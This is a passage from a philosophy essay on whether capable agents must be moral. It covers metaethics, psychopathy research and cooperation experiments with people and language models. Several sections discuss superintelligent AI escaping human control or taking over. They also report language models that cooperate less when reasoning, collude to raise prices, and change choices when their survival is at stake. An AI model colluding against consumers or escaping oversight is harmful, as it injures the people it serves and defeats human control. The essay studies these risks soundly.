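In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues against Williams from a point Williams concedes. Williams imagines a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care, and he allows us to call the man cruel. Scanlon argues that calling him cruel means that he fails to respond as he should to what he is doing to her. If so, her suffering must be a reason for him even though he can't see it. Scanlon also denies that such a man must be irrational, a word he reserves for people who don't respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons. This largely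 answers Williams's complaint about bluff, because the man could be missing a reason without making any error in his reasoning. Someone who is colour-blind can likewise reason perfectly and still miss the difference between red and green apples.

Williams could still reply that not every fault is a failure to see a reason. A blunt knife is a bad knife, but it has no reason to be sharp. To show that cruelty differs from bluntness, Scanlon needs the very idea in dispute, that agents can have reasons they would never recognise.

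Reasons for belief offer some support for external reasons. If the evidence shows that a man's wife is having an affair, he has a reason to believe it, however much he wants not to. Critics of Williams ask why reasons for action should depend on desires if reasons for belief don't. One possible answer is that belief aims at truth, whereas action aims at satisfying some desire. An agent also has more to lose by ignoring reasons for belief. A machine that ignored evidence would predict badly and get fewer apples, but it could get more by ignoring Ben's suffering.

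Enoch's argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) starts from the experience of making a decision. Someone choosing between law school and a graduate programme in philosophy is trying to find out which choice makes more sense, not just waiting to see which desire turns out stronger, and so she assumes that there is an answer. Enoch thinks we are as entitled to believe in truths about reasons as physicists are to believe in electrons. Physicists need electrons to explain what they observe, and we need truths about reasons to deliberate, which we can't stop doing.

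One objection to Enoch's argument is that an assumption can be indispensable and still be false. A climber may be unable to jump a crevasse unless she believes she will make it, and may fall in anyway. Enoch replies that our trust in explanation faces the same objection, since the universe might not be explicable to us. Even if he is right, his argument supports only the claim that there are some truths about reasons. He needs a further argument to show that any of them require the machine to spare Ben.

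Robust realists also have to explain how we could know such truths. Street argued in 2006 that evolution shaped what we value, and that it favoured parents who cared for their children because those children survived, whether or not caring for them was good. If moral truths don't depend on us at all, evolution would have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence. Enoch answers that survival is at least somewhat good, so creatures whose values evolved to promote it would tend to have roughly correct values. But he has to assume that survival is good, and Street asks how he could know that.

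### Whether you should maximise helium

If what we ought to do doesn't depend on what we could ever care about, it might turn out to be something absurd. In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether the highest good could be to produce as much helium as possible. He is asking what a person should do all things considered, not just morally. People might find, check and fully understand a proof of this and still be no more interested in helium than before. Some might start making it because they wanted to do what was right. They might look for things to like about it, bring up their children to love it or try to rewire their own brains.

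He compares three views by what they imply about a paperclip maximiser that has thought everything through:

| View | What the maximiser should do | What it would want after ideal reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | Promote flourishing, or whatever is truly good | Make paperclips |
| Internalist realism | Promote flourishing, or whatever is truly good | The same |
| Internalist anti-realism | Make paperclips | Make paperclips |

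Carlsmith says internalist realism is the view that appeals to him most. On this view, if helium were good, anyone who fully understood why would come to want it. But it is very hard to explain how merely learning a fact could change an agent's goals, whatever they were before. Internalist anti-realism makes what an agent should do depend on what it would want with full understanding, so a paperclip maximiser should make paperclips even if this means killing someone. Externalist realism avoids both problems, but it allows that you could complete all inquiry and still find no appeal in what you should do.

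Carlsmith illustrates this with a prisoner in hell. Demons tell him that God wants him to accept an endless punishment without trying to escape. On either internalist view, he can at least be confident that if he ought to submit, he would see why once he understood everything. On externalist realism, it might be right for him to submit even though no amount of wisdom would show him why.

Some people who separate ethics from motivation can still deny that making helium might be the highest good. Railton ties rightness to people's interests, so on his view making helium that benefits nobody couldn't be the highest good. A robust realist can say that the basic moral truths are necessary, so helium could no more be the highest good than 7 could be an even number. This reply is fair if we know what those truths are. But if our evidence for them is our sense of what matters, and that sense comes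 from what we happen to care about, we can't use it to show that we aren't the ones missing something. Robust realists can say the machine ought to spare Ben, although it will never see why, because they think moral truths don't depend on what anyone cares about. But that independence also makes it possible that we, like the machine, can't see what we ought to do.

### Living with error theory

Mackie and Joyce accept the argument's conclusion, so they must deny that genocide is wrong. They don't have to say that it is permissible, because they think claims that an act is permissible are also untrue. By the same reasoning, they would also deny that the machine is entitled to Ben's harvest.

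Error theorists disagree about what to do next. Abolitionists would more or less stop using moral language. Fictionalists, including Joyce, would go on saying that stealing is wrong without asserting it as a literal truth, somewhat as people talk about the characters in a novel. Mackie spent much of his book working out rules that people could adopt for purposes they share, which is why its subtitle speaks of inventing right and wrong. (The essay *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind, against the usual reading.)

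Someone who is more confident that torture is wrong than that reasons depend on motives can also run the argument in reverse and conclude that Williams is mistaken. Error theorists will answer that confidence in a moral belief is poor evidence for it if upbringing and evolution would have produced that confidence even if the belief were false. That answer weakens the reversed argument but doesn't establish Williams's view, which also rests partly on how plausible people find it.

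### Harman's contented killer

Gilbert Harman accepted a view of reasons like Williams's but limited its consequences. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he imagines a contented employee of a criminal firm called Murder, Incorporated. He grew up respecting the firm's other members and despising everyone else. His employers send him to kill a bank manager, and nothing about the manager gives him any reason to hesitate.

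Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill his victim, or that it would be wrong *of him* to do so, because such statements imply that he has a reason to hold back. But we can still call him a criminal and an enemy, and send the police after him. Similarly, Harman calls Hitler evil but finds it odd to say that he ought not to have ordered the killings. Harman also imagines visitors from outer space who have no concern for human life. We would fight them and think them dreadful, but we wouldn't say that they ought to have acted otherwise.

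On Harman's (1978) view, moral requirements exist, but only for agents with suitable motives. This goes beyond saying that different people have different duties. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but both may be subject to one principle, that people should drive on the side that law and custom require. Harman thinks that duties can also differ with no shared principle behind them, so that the bank manager's neighbours are subject to a demand not to kill him and the contented employee isn't.

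This seems a reasonable way to describe a hostile alien, but it gives odd results for humans. Suppose two men commit identical murders, and one feels slight sympathy that he ignores while the other feels nothing. On Harman's view, only the man who felt sympathy did what he ought not to have done. Harman can still condemn the other man as more evil, but it remains strange that a person could escape an obligation by becoming more ruthless.

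We also tell small children that they ought not to bite people, even when they don't yet care very much about those people. Harman could say that this is a way of giving them a motive. Williams similarly says that blame may give a person who wants others' respect a reason to behave better, even if he had none before. Neither method would work on the apple machine, because it cares about people's opinions of it only if they affect its supply of apples.

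### Four combinations

Whether moral facts exist is largely independent of how capable agents behave. Mackie's *Inventing Right and Wrong* discusses a thought experiment by R. M. Hare in which one world has objective values built into it and another has had them annihilated. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things. Hare concluded that there was no real difference between the two. Mackie agreed that people's concerns could be the same in each, but thought that the first world would contain something that validated some of those concerns and that the second would lack it.

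If all objective values could disappear without changing anyone's behaviour, all four combinations below are possible. "Well" here means roughly keeping promises and sparing others harm, since in a world without moral facts no conduct could count as doing what morality requires.

| | Capable agents behave well | Capable agents behave badly |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts exist | Theft is objectively wrong. A brilliant thief leaves Ben's trees alone because a watchman would catch her. | Theft is objectively wrong. The apple machine knows this and takes the harvest anyway. |
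| No moral facts exist | Error theory is true. A brilliant doctor who loves her patients sits up with them all night. | Error theory is true. The coherent Caligula tortures his prisoners, and no moral truth counts against it. |

An agent's motives can be independent of what it morally ought to do. A thief who fears the watchman would avoid him even if theft were not wrong, and a doctor who loves her patients would love them whether or not she ought to. A proof of moral realism would therefore not make a machine any safer, and evidence that capable agents cooperate would not show that anyone ought to cooperate.

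People's beliefs about morality can affect how they behave. Someone who spares Ben only because she thinks theft is wrong might rob him after reading Joyce. But her behavior depends on her belief, not on whether there are moral facts. She would have spared him while she believed in moral facts even if there were none, and Joyce might convince her even if he were mistaken. The facts themselves would affect behavior if understanding them always gave agents an overriding motive to comply.

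### Theories that join the two questions by definition

Some theories define morality by what rational agents would do or want, so under them a fully rational agent can't break a moral requirement. For David Gauthier, moral requirements are constraints that rational agents would agree to and would have reason to keep. If an agent becomes so powerful that it has no reason to respect a constraint, the constraint no longer applies to it. Carrier's definition has the same effect, because he counts whatever an agent has overriding reason to do as moral for that agent.

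Smith thinks an act is right if all fully rational agents would converge on wanting it done, and he admits that if they wouldn't converge, there are no moral facts. For Smith, a coherent Caligula who stayed cruel after perfect reflection would therefore be evidence against moral facts. For Railton or Parfit, he would only be evidence that someone can understand what is right and not care. For Harman, whether Caligula *ought* to stop depends on his motives, but whether he is evil doesn't.

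This disagreement affects what we could learn from studying a powerful agent. Suppose we found that it had nothing to gain by treating weaker people fairly and no wish to do so. Gauthier would have to say it owed them nothing, while Parfit could say it still owed them just as much but that they would need some other protection.

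## Whether abler agents in fact behave better

How much protection weaker people need depends partly on whether capable agents tend to care about others. Even if someone could build a brilliant agent that cares only about apples, such agents might be rare, because the usual ways of becoming intelligent might also teach this concern for others. This is a claim about how minds develop, so we can compare it with evidence about children, offenders, students and language models.

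### Learning from other people

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common basis. If so, removing either ability would damage the other. If engineers could instead add ethics to a finished intelligence as a separate part, they could also remove it without making the system less intelligent.

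Railton's main evidence comes from infants. An infant can't check whether her eyes are reliable without using them, so she has to trust them before she has any evidence that she should. She also has to trust people this way, because if she relied on nobody until they had proved reliable, she would never have the experiences that could show her whom to trust. He compares this early trust to cooperating in the first round of a repeated game. The infant then becomes more selective as she learns who deserves her trust.

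Infants also cooperate in a more literal sense. By their second year, they try to help an adult stranger finish a task, without encouragement or a promised reward. Toddlers who succeed at a task with a new partner share what they gain. Railton thinks these habits explain much of what humans can do. A two-year-old child is said to be about as good at solving problems alone as a two-year-old chimpanzee, but she can join other people in a shared task and learn from what they know.

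To predict other people, a child also has to understand that they want and believe different things from her, and moral judgement requires the same understanding. Children who have more of this understanding tend to get on better with their peers, even when researchers control for other abilities. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton concludes that children learn much of their ethics the way they learn language, from experience and with little explicit teaching, and he thinks artificial systems might be able to do the same.

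But an agent can understand what people want without caring whether they get it. A confidence trickster needs to understand his victims well. If the apple machine works out that Ben is hungry, it can predict when he will guard his trees. Railton recognises the difference between understanding and caring, and says that a system would need to give other people's goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions as well as model them. His evidence about prediction doesn't explain where that weight would come from.

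Railton's argument about early trust is more promising because it concerns what infants are disposed to do, not just what they understand. Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities, and that Railton's argument doesn't attempt this. This seems slightly unfair, since Railton does argue that an infant who refused to cooperate would fail to learn. But the infant might not need to value cooperation for its own sake. She depends on her carers, so cooperating with them would serve almost any goal she had. A machine that learns from a library benefits from centuries of other people's cooperation without having cooperated with anyone.

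Railton partly anticipates this. He says that a clever manipulator can exploit a community that shares knowledge, but that exploiting such a community is different from building and sustaining one. Self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage, so their designers have a good reason to make them cooperative. But this gives a single car no reason to share its data if it can read the other cars' data without sharing.

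### What psychopaths understand

If Railton is right that moral concern and good reasoning have a common root, people with little moral concern should also reason less well. He cites research that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves. But he also mentions people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others, so a lack of moral concern doesn't always come with poor planning.

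Psychologists have also tested whether psychopaths understand morality. One test asks whether an act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it. Most people think hitting another child would still be wrong but talking in class would not. James Blair (1995) gave a version of this test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British high-security hospitals. The psychopaths were much worse at telling the two kinds of act apart, and tended to say that both would still be wrong. They may not have seen the difference, or they may have been trying to make a good impression.

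In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to rule out the second explanation by giving 109 prisoners a version of the test in which calling everything morally wrong would not earn a good score. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ helped to predict it. This suggests that intelligence can improve moral understanding without improving conduct.

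A review of many such studies, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018), found that psychopathy was only weakly related to unusual moral judgements. The correlations were about 0.16 for decisions about moral dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning. Squaring these gives the share of variation that psychopathy accounted for, which was roughly 3 per cent for decisions and 1 per cent for reasoning.

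These results make it hard to believe that people who understand morality well will usually care about it. A strong internalist could still say that the prisoners were only reporting what other people call wrong, and a questionnaire can't rule this out. Prison samples also leave out psychopaths clever or careful enough to avoid conviction, so psychopaths in general may plan better than these samples suggest.

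### Intelligence that can question its goals

Intelligence might also improve an agent's conduct by leading it to question its goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Its premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that people may build superintelligent AI, which would then be out of their control.

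Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. An agent that could escape human control would need an improved version of humans' general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is much the same as instrumental rationality. If the premises are about different abilities, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

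Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Programs such as AlphaZero already have superhuman instrumental intelligence at chess and Go, but they are no threat because they have no information about anything beyond the board. If intelligence means general intelligence, it should include the ability to think about goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize that this was wasting her life and stop. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a more intelligent agent from doing the same.

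Häggström divides the possible answers into four. The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, able but unwilling to reflect, willing to reflect but not to revise them, or willing to revise them but not to act on the new ones. He rejects the first answer because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can, and the last because an agent's goals are just what it acts to achieve. He expects that a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goal but would hardly ever revise it, for the same reason that his paperclip maximiser kept its goal.

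Müller and Cannon also find it arbitrary that their Go-playing machine could discover that killing everyone would help it win, but not that this would be bad. Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from coming to accept it. For example, a more intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it. If "bad" means "likely to reduce the number of games I win", the machine can consider whether killing everyone is bad and correctly conclude that it isn't. He suggests that people change their goals more readily than such a machine would because they are confused about what they want, and that this needn't be a sign of greater intelligence.

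Dung also argues that a superintelligence may well be able to reconsider its goal and still have no motive to change it. This is a good reply if the agent has one clear goal. But Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals because two of them conflict, and most people have many goals. Ada wants apples and also wants to be a good friend to Ben. If she thinks carefully, she may decide that the friendship matters more and stop taking his apples. A machine whose goals are apples and pears could think just as carefully and decide only how many of each to grow. So reflection can improve an agent's conduct only if the agent already cares about something that gives it a reason not to behave badly.

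### Values as a guide to what is relevant

The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen goes further and argues that intelligence could not work in the real world without a rich set of values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities, so Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, concludes that no agent could choose its actions by working out how well each possible plan would serve a single goal.

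Animals avoid this difficulty because evolution has given them many separate values that direct their attention. A bird that tastes a bitter berry spits it out without calculating its chance of being poisoned. Heylighen thinks language models have a similar advantage. They learn from human writing which words would plausibly come next, and what people find plausible depends on their values and knowledge. If someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, its answer will involve wire and machinery rather than making paperclips out of people, because almost nothing in its training text would make that a plausible suggestion.

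An agent that judged everything by the number of paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle. It might replace wooden beams with metal ones because of termites, then have to worry about rust. Heylighen thinks such an agent would never finish planning, so it could never take over the world.

Heylighen is right that an agent needs shortcuts, but they don't have to be moral ones. Chess programs are designed only to win, and they have beaten the best human players for decades by estimating how promising each position is and ignoring the unpromising ones. A burglar also uses shortcuts to decide which houses to look at. Heylighen answers that most shortcuts work only for one kind of problem. This is true of the ones chess programs use, but it doesn't follow that shortcuts for a wider range of problems must include concern for people.

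Heylighen's argument works better for systems that get their shortcuts from human writing, though people also write about fraud, torture and war. He says that writers usually condemn such things, so a model is unlikely to recommend them. But if someone asks for the next chapter of a crime novel, a murder may be the most plausible continuation. Developers also train many models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, and Heylighen himself warns that strong pressure to maximise one measure leads systems to exploit loopholes. His argument is therefore a reason to expect decent conduct from systems that mainly imitate decent people, but it doesn't show that a system trained in some other way would have to be decent to be clever.

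### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Experiments with people offer more direct evidence about whether intelligence makes agents more cooperative. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports experiments with 792 people, mainly students at the University of Warwick who had never studied game theory. In one part, participants took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play repeated games for money. Without telling them, the researchers had split them into a higher-scoring group and a lower-scoring group.

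In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the same two players would play another. When a game ended, each player got a new partner.

The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring group. The higher-scoring players also earned more.

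The researchers also had separated groups play three other games. In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. In a battle of the sexes, players can coordinate in two ways, each player prefers a different one, and both get nothing if they fail. The natural solution is to take turns. In a modified version of that game, both players could instead compromise in every round and get 48 each, but either could get 52 by breaking the compromise.

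| Game | Most a player could gain at once by breaking the usual agreement | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | Higher-scoring group cooperated much more |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 4 | Higher-scoring group compromised more |
| Stag hunt | Nothing | No substantial difference |
| Battle of the sexes | Nothing | Higher-scoring group coordinated slightly faster |

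So intelligence made a lasting difference only when a player could make an immediate gain that would lead to a larger loss later. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who broke off cooperation gained 2 points once and could lose 23 in every later round. With a 75 per cent chance of continuing, there would be three more rounds on average, so she risked 69 points to gain 2. Proto and colleagues found that players in the group with lower intelligence scores were more likely to defect right after mutual cooperation. They compare this to a known kind of mistake in which people understand a rule but fail to apply it.

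The higher-scoring players do not seem to have been kinder. When the researchers asked people whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. If anything, the higher-scoring players were quicker to punish defection. Agreeableness, as measured by personality tests, made people cooperate more, but the effect faded as the session went on.

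The higher-scoring players also cooperated less when another round was less likely. With only a 50 per cent chance of another round, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one unusual session. We can see why by comparing constant defection with permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the partner defects and defecting from then on. Against a retaliator, retaliation earns more than defection because both players cooperate throughout. Against a constant defector, it earns 13 points less because the retaliator cooperates in the first round and the defector doesn't. At a 75 per cent chance of continuing, retaliation is the better choice if at least 16 per cent of partners are retaliators. At 50 per cent, at least 38 per cent must be, so a clever player needs much more confidence in the others before she will cooperate.

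When the researchers mixed people of different abilities, cooperation rose over the session among both the higher and the lower scorers. People in the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 14 per cent less than people in mixed groups and earned about 3.5 points less per round. The higher scorers in mixed groups do not seem to have exploited the others, since everyone was earning nearly the same by the end. The researchers suggest that more intelligent players taught their partners to cooperate by punishing them when they didn't.

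This changes when people know how intelligent their partners are. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted partners of lower ability less. In a battle of the sexes game where the two outcomes were only slightly unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. When the outcomes were more unequal, they gave way instead. So even small differences in ability can disrupt cooperation if the abler player knows about them, as a highly capable machine probably would.

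In *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), Garett Jones found a similar link between ability and cooperation across American universities. He combined the results of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run there between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Universities also differ in wealth, culture and who chooses to study there, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that sorts people by their own scores.

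Intelligence has mixed effects in other games. Proto and colleagues describe a trust game in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who can then send some back. Stephen Burks and colleagues found in 2009 that people with higher IQ scores sent more when they moved first. When they moved second, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones. In the centipede game, players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing sum of money. Reasoning backwards from the last turn implies that the first player should stop at once, even though both could earn more by continuing. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2009) found that people better trained in this kind of reasoning stayed closer to that prediction and so cooperated less.

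These experiments support the view that clever people are better at seeing when cooperation benefits them. Every player could punish her partner by defecting, so the experiments provide little evidence about how clever people treat someone who can't retaliate. The stakes were also low. Proto and colleagues' participants earned about £20 each on average, and nobody could take everything their partner owned.

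### Language models in social dilemmas

Researchers have given language models the same kinds of game, often comparing models that answer immediately with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing first. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game in which each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a shared pool. The experimenters double the pool and divide it equally among the players. In a game of four, players who contribute get back only 50 of their 100 points from their own contribution, but everyone ends up with 200 if all four contribute.

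Li and Shirado found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers immediately, contributed 96 per cent of the time, while the company's reasoning model o1 contributed 20 per cent. They also tested models from other developers, using six games in total, and found that reasoning models tended to cooperate less and to punish selfish players less. When models played repeatedly, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

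GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that reasoning made the difference. But Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before choosing, and it contributed much less often than when it answered straight away. This is better evidence because both conditions used the same model.

Keeping the points is the dominant strategy in a game played only once, so a model that reasons its way to this answer has understood the game. Reasoning models did badly in repeated games, which is more surprising because Proto and colleagues found that more intelligent people did well in them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a repeated public goods game where players could pay to reward or punish one another. Some ordinary language models established and sustained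 high levels of cooperation, while reasoning models such as the o1 series struggled to cooperate.

A reasoning model might do badly here because it reasons poorly and treats each round as a separate game. It might also have learned during training that the textbook answer to such games is selfish. Neither explanation implies that a better reasoner would cooperate less. If the first explanation is right, greater skill should make the model cooperate more, as it did with the students.

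*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann and colleagues, 2025) tested models in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game where the more profitable choice also broke a moral norm. The models varied widely in how often they did the right thing, and none did it consistently. Their choices depended on how the researchers described the situation, what the other player did and whether the model's own survival in the game was at risk. We would expect this pattern if several learned tendencies were competing with one another, but not from an agent that had discovered what morality requires and always acted on it.

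All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. We have no good reason to assume that the newer models would contribute 20 per cent of the time, or 96 per cent. Each new model gets a different mixture of practice at solving problems and training to be helpful and to refuse some requests. If a later model gave more, this might be because it reasoned better or because its developer had trained it to be more generous, and we couldn't tell which from its choices alone. The models also stood to lose only imaginary points, and a model that gives those away might behave differently if it could gain something it had learned to pursue.

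Models can also cooperate with one another in ways that harm people. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models setting prices for competing firms ended up charging more than a competitive market would allow. These models would score highly on a test that measured only how well models work together.

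### Training on a world that does not respond

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the usual way of building AI systems makes them unlikely to cooperate, however capable they become. Developers train a system on a fixed collection of text, reward it by a fixed standard and measure its progress with fixed tests. A system that has learned to treat the world as fixed will be unprepared for people, firms and other AI systems, which change in response to what it does.

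Suppose a machine studies ten years of records and finds that Ben is away at market on the same day every year. It plans to take his apples on that day each year. But the records come from a time when nobody was using them to rob him. After the first theft, Ben will change his routine or hire a watchman, and the pattern the machine relied on will disappear. The more aggressively the machine exploits the pattern, the sooner it will disappear. Trivedi and colleagues call such behaviour "self-undermining".

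In their own example, several AI restaurant-booking systems learn to make extra reservations so that their users will be sure of a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and other systems raise prices because demand seems high. Each system does what its designers wanted, but some tables stay empty while hundreds of people can't get dinner.

Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which the members of a society settle on a good equilibrium and avoid bad ones. This is broader than choosing the cooperative move in a game, and it can include competition. A repeated game can have many equilibria, some of them very unfair, as the arrangement between Ada and Ben showed. A system that only predicts what others will do and picks its best reply does not help choose a better equilibrium.

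Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent system could predict how people would respond to it. Nobody has data on how people will react to a system unlike any before it. People who know that a system is predicting their behaviour may change it in response. There are also too many people, institutions and machines to model all their possible responses together. Even if a system overcame these problems, people might reject decisions it made for them without giving them a say, and the arrangement would then break down.

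These are real difficulties, but a system doesn't need perfect predictions to do better than its rivals. It could also go on learning after its release. Chess and Go programs already learn by playing against opponents that improve as they do, so machine learning doesn't require a fixed environment. Trivedi and colleagues would welcome learning of this kind, since they want developers to test systems against agents that adapt. But this training made the Go programs better at winning without making them more considerate. A system that learns that others will respond has a reason to take their responses into account, as Hume's knave does.

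Trivedi and colleagues also reject the idea that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems. Competition favours cooperation when the same partners meet repeatedly, can recognise one another and can punish cheats before they do too much damage. They argue that AI systems often deal with people anonymously or through intermediaries, and that a developer can retrain a system or release it through another company so that nobody connects it with its past behaviour. This would make it much harder for customers to avoid a dishonest system than for villagers to avoid a dishonest grower.

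Their argument implies that an agent can become extremely good at solving fixed problems without learning to live with others, so its scores on such problems are poor evidence of how it will behave among people. It doesn't imply that intelligence makes agents worse. Their case that aggression defeats itself also depends on other people having time to respond. If the machine could take Ben's apples, his trees and his land on the first market day, it wouldn't matter that its records would be useless the following year.
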